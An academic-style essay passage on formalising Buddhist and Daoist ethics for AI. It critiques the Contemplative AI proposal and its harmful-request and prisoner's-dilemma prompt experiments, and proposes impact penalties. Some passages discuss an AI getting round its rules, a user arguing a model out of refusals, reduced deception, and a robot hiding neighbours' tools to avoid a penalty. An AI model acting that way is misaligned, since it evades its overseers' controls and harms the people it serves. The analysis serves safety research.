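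Such passages don't settle what kind of ethical theory Buddhism contains. Fink, in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*, accepts that Buddhist moral reasoning is often consequentialist but distinguishes three tasks: analysing what right action is, justifying a moral life, and giving a procedure for making decisions. The advice to Rāhula could be a decision procedure without being an account of what makes an action right.

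Charles Hallisey takes the absence of systematic theory in Buddhism as a sign of particularism. On his account, Buddhist stories make people sensitive to what matters in a situation, and people then handle conflicts without a general criterion. Finnigan replies that this account is itself an ethical theory in a broader sense, because it explains how Buddhist ethics works. This answers the charge that Buddhism has nothing to theorise about, but it is less help to a logician, who faces the same difficulty as with a particularist *Zhuangzi*.

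In a later survey, Finnigan sets three conditions for attributing a theory to Buddhists. The theory must agree with the Four Noble Truths, the Buddha's central teaching on suffering and its end. It must also be consistent with some Buddhist metaphysics or theory of knowledge, and plausibly reconstruct the reasoning in some canonical text. Finnigan thinks both consequentialist and virtue theories can probably meet all three.

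The two theories would need different formulas. If nirvāṇa is a state that good actions bring about, abstaining from killing is a means to it. Maṇḍana's instrument operator would nearly fit, but his definition requires an instrument to guarantee its result, and abstaining from killing doesn't guarantee nirvāṇa. If nirvāṇa is a way of life, abstaining from killing is part of it, and the logic needs a part-whole relation. In ordinary cases the same actions are right under both theories, but the theories are more likely to differ when one killing would prevent several. A means can be replaced by a better one, whereas a way of life that excludes killing cannot easily include an exception.

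A modeller also has to choose among Buddhist texts. Buying meat from a butcher does not meet the definition of killing above, and the Buddha did not prohibit meat in his early teachings. In at least three Mahāyāna scriptures, however, he argues that Buddhists should be vegetarian and explains the earlier teaching as a provisional step. Finnigan calls vegetarianism virtually definitive of Chinese Buddhism, while in India, Tibet and much of South East Asia it was arguably never so central. Both sides of this dispute use the same wording of the precept, so a modeller would need an extra axiom to decide between them.

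The Mīmāṃsā project extracted axioms from arguments about particular rituals, which shows that axioms can be written without a finished theory. The monastic code is probably the most promising Buddhist material for this method. According to Vividness, it has between 227 and 366 rules, depending on the version, and orders them by the seriousness of the offence. Deontic logic could represent such rules more easily than an undertaking or a state of mind. But many of the rules concern matters such as what monks should wear, so formalising them would produce a logic of monastic discipline that left out most of what Buddhists say about intention.

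## The four-cornered argument form and logics that tolerate contradiction

The formulas so far treat every claim as either true or false, never both. Buddhist texts often set out four possibilities, known as the catuṣkoṭi or "four corners": a claim may be true, false, both or neither.

In an early discourse, a wanderer named Vaccha asks the Buddha whether an enlightened person exists after death, does not exist, both exists and does not exist, or neither. The Buddha holds none of these views. In *Nāgārjuna's catuṣkoṭi*, Westerhoff (2006) finds two motives for refusing all four answers to a question. Sometimes the question is a waste of time, as when a man won't let a surgeon remove a poisoned arrow until he knows who shot it. At other times the question doesn't fit its subject, as when someone asks which way a flame went after it was put out.

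Nāgārjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school around 200 CE, usually argued by rejecting all four corners. For example, he argues that things do not arise from themselves, from other things, from both or from neither. He does this to show that nothing has an independent nature, the doctrine of emptiness. He also says that one should not assert "empty", "non-empty", both or neither. Other Buddhist passages use the four corners differently. The Buddha sorts ascetics into those who torment themselves, others, both or neither, and recommends the last group. In one verse Nāgārjuna seems to affirm all four corners, saying that everything is real, not real, both and neither.

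### Why classical logic seems not to fit

The obvious translation of the four corners is:

1. p
2. ¬p
3. p ∧ ¬p
4. ¬(p ∨ ¬p)

In classical logic, the third corner is a contradiction that implies the first two, and the fourth is equivalent to the third. Rejecting all four also produces a contradiction, because rejecting p means asserting ¬p, and rejecting ¬p means asserting p. Since a contradiction classically implies everything, Nāgārjuna would be committed to every claim, including the claim that things have independent natures.

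The incompatibility objection arises here too. In classical logic, every claim is either true or false, and not both. Buddhists who use the four corners seem to deny this, so, according to the objection, classical logic must misrepresent them. Christopher Rahlwes (2022) notes that logicians have argued about the scheme for nearly a century.

### Priest's four values

The philosopher Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true, proposed a solution in 2010. He used first degree entailment, an existing logic with four values: t (true only), f (false only), b (both) and n (neither).

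The rules for "not" and "and" are the familiar ones, except that they treat truth and falsity separately. ¬p is true if p is false, and false if p is true. Negation therefore swaps t and f but leaves b and n unchanged. p ∧ q is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false:

| p ∧ q | q is t | q is b | q is n | q is f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p is t** | t | b | n | f |
| **p is b** | b | b | f | f |
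| **p is n** | n | f | n | f |
| **p is f** | f | f | f | f |

The least obvious entry is the conjunction of b and n, which has the value f. It is false because the b part is false as well as true, and it is not true because the n part is not true.

An inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true (t or b) to a conclusion that is not. Suppose p is b and q is f. Then p ∧ ¬p is b, which is at least true, while q is only false, so a contradiction no longer implies everything. The classical proof that it does goes from p to "p or q", then uses ¬p to reach q. This last step works only if ¬p rules out p, which fails when p is both true and false.

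Priest adds a truth predicate to state the corners inside the logic. The third corner becomes "p is true and p is false", and the fourth becomes "p is not true and p is not false". These are no longer equivalent, because a claim can be false without failing to be true.

### A fifth value for the rejection of all four

If Nāgārjuna rejects all four corners, a claim seems to need some further status. Priest therefore describes a logic with a fifth value, e, which does not count as true. A compound has the value e if any of its parts does. One drawback is that p no longer implies "p or q", since q might have the value e.

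In 2010 Priest offered this logic as an option but doubted that Nāgārjuna needed it. Nāgārjuna argues by elimination. If nirvāṇa had an independent nature, it would have to exist, not exist, do both or do neither. Each is impossible, so it has no independent nature. A fifth possibility would leave the argument incomplete. On this reading, Nāgārjuna denies the four corners only under an assumption he wants to refute.

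Priest's 2018 book gives the fifth value a larger role and interprets it as "ineffable". Kapsner (2020), in *Cutting Corners*, objects that ineffability is not the same sort of thing as truth or falsity. Nobody treats "clumsily phrased" as a truth value, because a clumsily phrased sentence can still be true. Similarly, a state of affairs might obtain even if nobody can put it into words. Kapsner would keep the four values and read the denials as a comment on language, meaning that Vaccha doesn't have the right words for what he is asking about. This objection and Priest's own earlier doubt make the fifth value hard to defend as a reading of Nāgārjuna, although the mathematics is sound.

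### When everything becomes obligatory

The four-valued logic can also be applied to duties. Suppose a robot on a night ward ought to wake a patient for his medicine (p) and also ought to let him sleep (¬p). Let q be "the robot floods the ward". As with the stolen sheep, dropping the axiom against conflicts isn't enough, because the robot would still have a duty to do everything. This version of the derivation combines the two duties first:

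1. Op (premise)
2. O¬p (premise)
3. O(p ∧ ¬p) (from 1 and 2, because duties combine)
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q (a theorem of classical logic)
5. Oq (from 3 and 4, by the consequence rule)

A logic that tolerates contradiction blocks line 4. Suppose claims can have any of the four values in the acceptable worlds, and Op requires only that p be at least true in each of them. If there is only one acceptable world, where p is b and q is f, then lines 1 to 3 hold but Oq does not. The robot therefore has a dilemma but no duty to flood the ward.

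This doesn't require any contradiction to be true in the actual world. "The robot ought to wake the patient" and "the robot ought not to wake the patient" are not each other's negations, so only the ideal worlds are inconsistent. But in line 3 the robot still has a duty both to wake the patient and not to wake him, which violates the principle that "ought" implies "can".

A logician can avoid this by blocking line 3 instead. The two duties have different sources, namely the doctor's orders and the patient's wishes. If Op means that at least one source requires p, duties from different sources need not combine, and the logic inside each source can stay classical. Conflicting duties are therefore not enough of a reason to adopt Priest's logic. (The Mīmāṃsā logics take another route and exclude conflicts under the same condition.)

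The four-valued approach also loses a useful inference. Suppose the robot ought to fetch the pills itself or call a nurse, and it ought not to fetch them itself. It should conclude that it ought to call a nurse. But in a world where "the robot fetches the pills" is b and "the robot calls a nurse" is f, both premises hold and the conclusion fails. A designer would have to restore the inference for cases where nothing suggests a conflict. The source-based approach keeps the inference whenever both duties have the same source.

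Obligation has four corners of its own, which can be expressed without new truth values. There may be a duty to do something, a duty not to do it, both duties, or neither. Having both duties is a dilemma, while having neither makes the act optional, as with humming.

### Refusing to assert

Several scholars of Madhyamaka think that Nāgārjuna's denials introduce no new truth value. Siderits (2019), reviewing Priest's 2018 book *The Fifth Corner of Four*, notes that all of Vaccha's questions presuppose an enlightened person to whom something happens after death. Buddhists hold that, strictly speaking, there is no such person. Siderits compares the questions to asking whether Lewis Carroll's borogoves were mimsy, not mimsy, both or neither. Priest objects that claims about nonexistent things belong in the "neither" corner. Siderits replies that this corner also presupposes that the subject exists,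 and denies only that the predicate applies to it.

Westerhoff reaches a similar view through an Indian distinction between two kinds of negation. "Seven is not yellow" may suggest that seven has some other colour (paryudāsa), or it may reject the assumption that numbers have colours (prasajya). On this reading, Nāgārjuna's denials of the four corners are prasajya denials, which reject the assumption that things have independent natures.

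Westerhoff suggests treating these denials as refusals to assert. This avoids the double negation problem, since "I do not assert that I do not assert p" does not amount to asserting p. *Illocution, No-Theory and Practice in Nagarjuna's Skepticism* (Berger, 1998) describes B. K. Matilal's similar view that Nāgārjuna refuses to make an assertion at all. Tom Tillemans objects that this makes Nāgārjuna sound uncommitted, when he clearly wants to establish something negative. Westerhoff replies that Nāgārjuna can decline all four answers and still assert his reason for doing so, which is that nothing has an independent nature.

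The commentaries support this reading. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Madhyamaka author, says that the denials are of the prasajya type, and he calls people who contradict themselves madmen. The third corner is often not a contradiction either, since "Things arise from both themselves and others" can mean that they arise partly from each. Priest can answer that Madhyamaka authors appeal to consistency only against opponents who accept it. In a review of Priest's book, Westerhoff (2019) worries that with this answer no passage could count against Priest.

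Kreutz (2019) raises another problem in *Recapture, Transparency, Negation and a Logic for the Catuskoti*: Nāgārjuna often reasons classically. Arguments by elimination normally rely on inferring q from "p or q" and "not p", which is invalid in first degree entailment. Priest can reply that Nāgārjuna eliminates options because they are absurd, and that not every contradiction is absurd, but he has to show this case by case.

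The verse that affirms all four corners is better evidence for Priest's reading. Some Tibetan commentators make the verse consistent by inserting "conventionally" and "ultimately", from the doctrine of the two truths, but those words are not in the text. The refusal reading has more textual support, while Priest's logic shows that the contradictory reading is at least coherent. Priest does not claim to give an authoritative interpretation of the texts.

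### What the refusal reading does to the formulas

If the denials are refusals, classical logic can represent them with an operator for assertion:

- ¬Assert(p)
- ¬Assert(¬p)
- ¬Assert(p ∧ ¬p)
- ¬Assert(¬(p ∨ ¬p))

These are consistent, because nobody has to assert every truth. The incompatibility objection then fails, because the tradition denies only that certain sentences make a claim, and classical logic doesn't presuppose that they do. On Priest's reading, the objection is right that the tradition is incompatible with classical logic, but the tradition can still be formalised in another logic.

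The four formulas leave out the reason for the refusal. They would be equally true of somebody who had never thought about p. To capture Nāgārjuna's reason, the logic also needs to record that p presupposes something false. Recording this would be useful in a machine. If a visitor asks a robot whether a patient has stopped hitting the nurses, and the patient never hit anyone, the robot should say so instead of answering yes or no.

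Refusing to assert is less useful for making decisions. When a patient's medicine is due, the robot on the night ward can decline to say whether it ought to wake him, but it will still either wake him or let him sleep.

### From a proposal to a machine

Logics with these four values are familiar in computing. *On the relationship between fuzzy logic and four-valued relevance logic* gives the values as unknown, true, false and contradiction. A database that receives conflicting reports about a patient's allergy can mark the claim as a contradiction without implying that the patient is both allergic and not allergic.

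Chhem, Cheab and colleagues (2025), in *Buddhist Mind for AI Machines*, propose using the four corners in machine ethics. In their example, a medical triage system has to decide whether to put the young before the old, or a patient with a better prognosis before one with greater social responsibilities. The system would treat a choice as both justifiable and unjustifiable, depending on the moral framework, and flag the conflict for a human. Chhem and colleagues describe no working system, but they suggest pilot projects in language processing and ethics simulations.

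Binary hardware need not be the obstacle they expect, because a program can store each claim as two bits, one for "true" and one for "false". Negation swaps the two bits. Joining two claims with "and" sets the result's "true" bit if both claims have theirs set, and its "false" bit if either claim does.

The triage example has a different weakness. It doesn't need the four corners, because "framework 1 justifies this choice" and "framework 2 does not" are consistent in classical logic. Flagging the disagreement is sensible, and a program could do it by comparing the two verdicts.

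### A logic without precepts

Even a working system would need ethical premises from outside the logic, because first degree entailment alone gives a robot no duties. Standard deontic logic makes every theorem obligatory, so it always yields some duties, if only trivial ones such as a duty that it rain or not rain. First degree entailment has no theorems, because a formula whose parts are all neither true nor false is itself neither. Adding a truth predicate produces some theorems, but they are about truth rather than conduct.

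A logic that tolerates contradiction works equally well with good and bad moral premises. One designer could give a robot the precept against killing and another could give a robot a duty to kill intruders, and the same truth tables would govern both robots' reasoning. The doctrine of emptiness doesn't provide a reason to prefer either premise, since it applies as much to poison as to medicine.

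## Buddhist ideas in the Contemplative AI proposal

Emptiness might make a machine safer by stopping it from clinging to its moral premises, even though it supplies none itself. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building emptiness and three other Buddhist ideas into AI systems. They doubt that rules alone will restrain a system much cleverer than its makers, because it may find ways round the rules. They want good conduct to come from how the system understands the world, so they chose principles that describe reality rather than prescribe actions.

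The main worry in the Contemplative AI proposal is a system that gets stuck on a goal. The proposal compares such a system to a climber so set on reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured climber on the way. There is nothing wrong with wanting to climb Everest, but he no longer notices anything else.

| Principle | Meaning | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Continuous awareness of one's own inner processes | Hidden subgoals and biases that nobody notices |
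| Emptiness | Goals, beliefs and values are provisional | Pursuing one goal at any cost |
| Non-duality | The line between self and other is a construction | Treating people as rivals or resources |
| Boundless care | Concern for the suffering of all beings | Harmless indifference |

The formulas in the Contemplative AI proposal are about probabilities and come from a theory called active inference. They include no operators for obligation or permission.

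### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of how brains, and perhaps machines, perceive and act. An agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, cause its observations, o. The prior, p(s), is the probability the agent assigns to each state before observing anything. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of each observation in each state. Surprise is usually measured as −log p(o), so observations that are less probable under the model are more surprising. The agent revises its beliefs and chooses its actions to keep surprise low.

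Calculating surprise exactly means adding up over every possible state, which is usually impractical. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief, q(s), and reduces a quantity called free energy:

F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / (p(o|s) p(s)) ] ds

F is never lower than the surprise, and it equals the surprise when q(s) is the belief given by Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot on a night ward is 90% sure that a patient is asleep. It then hears a cough, which has a probability of 20% if he is asleep and 80% if he is awake. If the robot keeps its old belief, F is 1.47. If it raises the probability that he is awake from 10% to 31%, F falls to its minimum of 1.35.

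The other way to reduce surprise is to act. In active inference, goals are a kind of prior too. A robot whose model predicts that its patient will be comfortable is surprised by signs of pain, and it can remove the surprise by adjusting his pillow. When it plans, it looks for the course of action that it expects to surprise it least. (The full theory also rewards gathering information, which is meant to stop an agent from avoiding surprise by sitting in a dark room.)

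### Each principle as a change to the model

Emptiness is the simplest case. Laukkonen and colleagues raise the prior to a power, α:

F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / (p(o|s) p(s)^α) ] ds

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. A lower α makes the agent rely less on its prior beliefs and more on its observations. After the cough, the robot's probability that the patient is awake would be 31% with α at 1, 57% with α at 0.5, and 80% with α at 0, where the prior has no effect.

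They would rather have the agent discover this attitude than have a designer impose it. One way is to give the precision of the prior, λ, a distribution of its own, h(λ), so that the agent can learn how far to trust its expectations:

p(s) = ∫ p(s|λ) h(λ) dλ

Another option is to let the agent learn that things are impermanent. An agent that sees its world constantly change has a reason to weaken its priors, since old expectations go out of date. But this depends on what the agent observes, and in a very stable ward the robot would learn to trust its priors more.

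Mindfulness adds levels to the model. The first level concerns the world, the second concerns where the agent's attention is, and the third concerns whether the agent is aware of where its attention is. With u for actions, including mental ones such as shifting attention, the model is

p(o₁, o₂, o₃, s₁, s₂, s₃, u₁, u₂) = p(o₁|s₁, γ₁) p(s₁|u₁) p(o₂|s₂, γ₂) p(s₂|u₂) p(o₃|s₃) p(s₃) p(u₁) p(u₂)

The γs are precisions, which set how much weight the robot gives to evidence. The state of attention, s₂, sets γ₁, and the state of awareness, s₃, sets γ₂. A robot absorbed in delivering medicines might give little weight to the sound of a patient calling, and the third level could detect this and increase the weight again. The formula gives the robot a way to monitor itself but no standard for what counts as going wrong, so it could also help a robot pursue harmful goals.

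For non-duality, the agent forms one joint belief about its own states, s, and those of its environment, e:

F = ∫ q(s, e) ln [ q(s, e) / (p(o|s, e, γₑ) p(s|e) p(e)) ] ds de

This formula does less than the accompanying text suggests. Any joint distribution over two variables can take the form p(s|e) p(e), even one where the agent and its surroundings are independent. A selfish agent could use the same equation. Laukkonen and colleagues also want to reduce the precision of any variable that represents a rigid boundary between self and other, but the formula contains no such variable. Its γₑ controls how much the environment's states contribute to the agent's evidence.

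For boundless care, the model includes other beings' well-being, w, and the agent's policies, u:

F_care = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / (p(o|s, w, γ_w) p(s, w|u) p(u)) ] ds dw du

The precision γ_w is high for signs of distress, so the agent gives them a lot of weight as evidence. This makes it good at detecting suffering, but that isn't enough to make it kind, since a torturer also needs to detect suffering. To be moved to help, the agent would need a prior expectation that other beings are well, so that their suffering comes as a surprise. The paper implies such a prior when it describes others' suffering as an error signal for the agent, but the formula doesn't specify it. Most of the ethics depends on this prior. To specify it, a designer would have to decide what well-being is, whose well-being counts and what to do when two beings' interests conflict.

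### Intelligence as the scope of care

The principle of boundless care builds on an earlier paper, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor and colleagues, 2022), which treats care as the driver of intelligence. As Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, an agent that tries to relieve a wider range of suffering extends its cognitive boundary, or "light cone", and so becomes more intelligent. The term is borrowed from physics and refers here to how far an agent's concerns reach in space and time. A bacterium responds to sugar close by, while a person may worry about the climate a century from now. A bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings from suffering, has concerns without limit.

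The care-based account implies that a system grows more caring as it grows more intelligent, which would be very good news for AI safety, but this link is partly a matter of definition. A chess program can beat every human player while having no concerns beyond the board, so on this account it has hardly any intelligence. Intelligence can be defined that way, but the definition doesn't change a system's ability to win at chess or break into a bank's computers. This kind of ability is what people worry about in an advanced AI system, and nothing in the definition implies that it grows along with care.

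The account is more plausible as a claim about motivation. An agent that wants to help many kinds of beings has to learn about all of them, so wide concern can motivate learning. Other wide goals can do the same. For example, a company that wanted to sell something to everyone on Earth would have to learn a lot about them.

### Contemplative prompts and harmful requests

Laukkonen and colleagues use active inference to explain their principles but do not insist on building systems with it. For language models, they suggest a written charter of contemplative principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, or training that rewards contemplative steps in its reasoning. They also mention fine-tuning a model so that its internal activity is more alike when it processes "self" and "other", a technique that reduced deception in earlier work. This last suggestion comes closest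 to making non-duality a property of the machine. Their two experiments simply add text to the prompt, so they test none of the formulas.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o responded to 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. In the control condition, it received only the request. In other conditions, it also received instructions about one of the principles or all four. The emptiness instructions, for example, told it to hold its objectives "lightly" and to treat directives as guidelines that depend on context. A further condition, "prior relaxation", had the model write about its possible biases, the harms that might follow and the limits of its knowledge before answering. GPT-4o also graded the answers out of 100.

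| Prompt | Average score | Gain over the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not significant) |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined prompt raised the average score by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.96), a large effect by the usual conventions. The significance tests treat the conditions as independent samples, although every condition used the same 100 requests. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, and might have detected an effect of the emptiness prompt too.

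It is less clear that the answers became safer. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance make up 40% of the score, and the contemplative prompts call for compassion and reflection. A rise of about 38 points in each of these three qualities would raise the total by the full 15.3 points even if the answers were as harmful as before.

One published example shows how this could happen. A user asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. Without added instructions, GPT-4o refuses, explains that manipulation is wrong and suggests an honest conversation or counselling. With the contemplative instructions, it also steers him away from manipulation, but talks about impermanence, grasping and the illusion of separate selves. Laukkonen and colleagues call the first answer solid but somewhat clinical and credit the second with deep wisdom. Both answers are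 safe, and some users would find the first more helpful.

In other examples, the responses differ in substance. When asked for the easiest way to impugn somebody's moral character, GPT-4o by itself explains how, with a warning, while the contemplative version suggests talking to the person instead.

### Contemplative prompts in the prisoner's dilemma

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model played 50 games of ten rounds against opponents that cooperated at various rates. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it cooperated fully whatever the prompt. Against the others, contemplative prompts made it cooperate much more often, though it was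 more cautious with the prompts about emptiness and mindfulness.

The reported effect size (Cohen's d) is above 7, which is extraordinary for a study of behaviour. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group, and that spread tends to be small when a language model gets the same prompt 50 times, because it does much the same thing each time. If a prompt raised cooperation from 20% to 90% and the standard deviation between games was ten percentage points, d would be 7. A figure this high indicates that the model responded very consistently, not that the prompt is seven times as useful as one with a d of 1.

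Laukkonen and colleagues also found that most of the prompts raised the two players' joint score, which they take as a sign that the model became more prosocial without becoming naive. The joint score can't show this, because it can rise even when the model is being exploited. Under the usual scoring, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. A model that cooperates with a constant defector scores 0 in every round, but the joint score is 5, compared with 2 if the model also defected. If the opponents' moves don't depend on the model's, more cooperation always raises the joint score. A test for naivety would measure the model's own score or whether it stops cooperating with an opponent who keeps defecting.

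GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025, so the two results provide little evidence about the models that people use at the end of 2026. Newer models may refuse harmful requests or cooperate without special instructions, in which case the prompts would improve them less. In an informal repetition of the game with three other models, the effect was smaller in the more capable ones, but three are too few to establish a trend. Interest in the idea has continued. *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a symposium in London where 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed whether Buddhist views of interdependence and emptiness could make AI safer. Several of the paper's co-authors belong to the network behind it.

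### Would plain words work as well?

A sceptic could say that putting Buddhist vocabulary in a prompt does not formalise Buddhist ethics. The prompts have no symbols, no rules of inference and no verdicts to check against the tradition. They also contain much ordinary moral advice. For example, the non-duality instructions in the first experiment tell the model to avoid "adversarial behaviors driven by self-centered priorities". If the model received similar instructions in the second experiment, it probably did not need a view about subject and object to conclude that it should cooperate.

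Some evidence suggests that plain wording, without Buddhist ideas, is enough. Phelps (2025) gave an older model, GPT-3.5, different roles to play in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about donating money. Altruistic and cooperative roles produced more cooperation and larger donations than a neutral control, while selfish and competitive roles produced less of both. In repeated games, the model also adjusted to its opponent's behaviour when given altruistic and cooperative roles. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they can't show which wording works better. That would require a direct comparison, for example between the boundless care prompt and an equally long one that asks the model to be kind and to consider everybody affected.

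Laukkonen and colleagues reply to a related doubt, that a machine without consciousness can't understand emptiness or non-duality. They say that functional analogues of the principles, such as flexible priors, may still make a system safer whether or not it experiences anything. Like Liu's functional morality, this reply works better as a defence of how a machine behaves than of the claim that it has the insight itself. Krägeloh and Berryman, in *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding*, hold that understanding non-duality requires a non-conceptual recognition beyond the ordinary division between subject and object, whereas a prompt can only supply more concepts. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that companies might call a product "mindful" as branding, and that a model's introspective language may be mere simulation.

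Part of this objection does not apply to the formulas, since they are at least formal, but little in them is Buddhist. For example, an engineer could lower α to stop a weather forecast from relying too heavily on last year's data.

None of the four principles is a precept, and most of the ethical content is in the instructions about care. These ask the model to interpret every rule in terms of relieving suffering and to apply rules flexibly. On this disputed point in Buddhist ethics, the instructions are closer to the Mahāyāna texts on compassionate killing than to the strict Theravāda view.

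### A boundary in the mathematics

Active inference seems a strange choice for expressing non-duality, because it begins by dividing an agent from its world. The agent's internal states affect the outside only through its actions, and the outside affects them only through its observations. Modellers call this boundary a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, b, the inside tells you nothing more about the outside:

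p(inside, outside | b) = p(inside | b) p(outside | b)

The incompatibility objection would be that the tool presupposes a separation between self and world that the proposal denies.

Laukkonen and colleagues have a good answer. They say that non-duality is an awareness that the distinction between oneself and everything else is constructed, and useful without being fundamental. An agent with this awareness can still tell its own body and actions from everything else. They accept that an agent needs some model of itself in order to act, and suggest a second process to correct the agent when it gives itself too much weight. Buddhists similarly called persons conventional, and a robot can use the word "I" without believing in a lasting self. The blanket is part of the modeller's description of the agent, which is separate from what the agent believes about the boundary.

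The objective of minimising free energy is harder to reconcile with non-duality. Each agent reduces its own free energy, so another being's pain matters to it as an error in its own model. Śāntideva argued that pain should be prevented because it is pain, no matter whose it is. An agent that attends to a crying patient to quieten its own error signal may do the right thing, but its reason for helping is still its own state. It might also find an easier way to stop the signal, such as moving out of earshot. A defender could say that human compassion works like this too, and that a well-built agent would expect its patient to be well and not merely quiet.

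Loosening the boundary between self and others also has a moral risk. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that insight into non-duality equates others' suffering with one's own, and so protects against deliberately causing harm. But people deliberately hurt themselves for a greater benefit, for example by having a tooth out, and they don't need anybody else's permission. A machine that saw no line between its patients and itself might likewise cause one patient pain to relieve another's, without asking. Asking for consent makes sense only if the person who would bear the pain is distinct from the one making the decision. The contemplative answer about the girlfriend does stress her freedom, so the model kept this idea, but the idea didn't come from non-duality.

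### Emptiness without the path

Buddhists usually learn about emptiness as part of a path that includes precepts, meditation and guidance from teachers. By the time they come to see all views as provisional, years of practice should have made it hard for them to be cruel. A machine given the doctrine without the training might loosen its good commitments along with its bad ones. Nāgārjuna gave a similar warning when he compared misunderstood emptiness to a snake picked up the wrong way.

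The formula for emptiness has this weakness because α applies to the whole prior, and goals are priors too. Suppose that a care robot's model favours leaving patients unhurt over hurting them by 99 to 1 and, through a flaw in its training, also favours finishing its round on time over finishing late by 99 to 1. If a designer lowers α to 0.5, each ratio becomes its square root, about 10 to 1. The change weakens the robot's preference for not hurting patients as much as its preference for punctuality.

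The first experiment gives the objection only slight support. The emptiness prompt on its own produced the smallest gain. Prior relaxation, which also asks a model to question its beliefs but has it consider possible harms and ethical issues first, did better. But it also gave the model an extra round of writing, which could explain the difference. If the emptiness prompt had seriously weakened the model's willingness to refuse, one would expect the average score to fall, and it did not. A stronger test would use a persistent user who argues that the model's objections to a harmful request are mere attachments.

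Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger and describe a pitfall called "cold wisdom", in which somebody grasps emptiness intellectually without becoming compassionate. They repeat the traditional comparison of wisdom and compassion to the two wings of a bird. They concede that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to make a system benevolent, so they add boundless care. They also think a machine could have an advantage over a human teacher who misuses his insights, because its designers could build the insights into its model of the world. This is a hope about future systems, since they accept that such an architecture needs a better scientific account of contemplative insight and further progress in active inference.

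Adding care works only if the agent holds it more firmly than everything else. If α weakens the prior that other beings are well, care weakens along with the rest. If it doesn't, the agent has one commitment that it does not treat as provisional. Yet the proposal says that no value holds in every context and that even a charter's clauses about emptiness should remain open to question.

One way out is to split the prior into two factors, c(s) for commitments and b(s) for ordinary goals and beliefs, and to apply α only to the second. The agent's revised belief would then be

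q(s) ∝ p(o|s) · c(s) · b(s)^α

A Madhyamaka philosopher could accept this, since a commitment can be conventional and still be firm. But somebody has to decide what goes into c(s), and the doctrine of emptiness provides no guidance on that. Buddhists use the precepts for this purpose and ask people to undertake them early in the path.

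## Daoist non-forcing as a limit on interference

The Contemplative AI proposal tries to make a machine hold its goals less tightly, whereas a Daoist alternative would limit what the machine does to reach them. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley ask when AI systems should favour minimal, non-coercive interventions in the spirit of wu wei. They have in mind rewarding "low-impact, reversible actions that still meet goals".

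Ghasemi and Crowley make the suggestion in one sentence, without giving a formula or reporting a test. AI safety researchers have tested other penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds, for reasons unrelated to Daoism. Such experiments can show whether an agent breaks fewer things, but not whether it acts by wu wei. Judging that requires a definite rule to compare with the Daoist texts.

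### A penalty for closing off options

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as many points of reward as it can, and an impact penalty takes points away for side effects. One simple version counts the options that a plan closes off, meaning things that people could do before and can't do afterwards:

score = R − λc

R is the reward, c is the number of options closed off, and the weight λ sets how much each of them matters.

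Suppose a robot looks after a park where rain floods a path. Plan A is a concrete drain across the lawn. It keeps the path dry all year and scores 10, but it rules out six uses of the lawn. Plan B is a shallow ditch. The path will still flood in the worst storms, so it scores only 8, but it rules out just one use.

| Weight λ | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
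| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Plan A |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 0 | Plan B |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 0 | Plan B |
| 9 | −44 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The robot digs the ditch at a weight of 0.5, as it would at any weight between 0.4 and 8. Above 8 it leaves the path flooded, which doesn't meet the goal. To prevent this, a designer could set a minimum reward and have the robot choose the plan that closes off the fewest options among those that reach the minimum. With a minimum of 8 the robot would still dig the ditch, and with a minimum of 9 it would lay the concrete.

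Ghasemi and Crowley describe affinity-based reinforcement learning, an existing method with the same structure. It subtracts a weighted penalty when the agent's behaviour departs from a template of virtuous behaviour, and they note that the template could include low impact. In a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player inspects travellers' documents at a border, a larger weight made the agent choose the virtuous action more often. This is some evidence that the mechanism works, but the test used a very simple world with a single agent.

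The count also needs a point of comparison. Suppose the park's neighbours are about to build a playground, which will rule out three uses of the lawn. If the robot compares the future lawn with today's, it loses 1.5 points by letting them build, so a penalty meant to prevent interference gives it a reason to hide their tools. The robot should instead compare each plan with what would happen if it did nothing. The playground would be built in that case too, so the robot loses no points by leaving the neighbours alone. This version is closer to chapter 57 of the *Daodejing*, where the sage ruler does not act and the people transform themselves.

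### What wu wei covers

"Wu wei" literally means "without doing", but scholars don't take it to mean inaction. In *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) relay a three-part account in which a person does not interfere when things are going well, acts without selfish desire when action is necessary, and always stays in line with the dao, without imposing artificial control.

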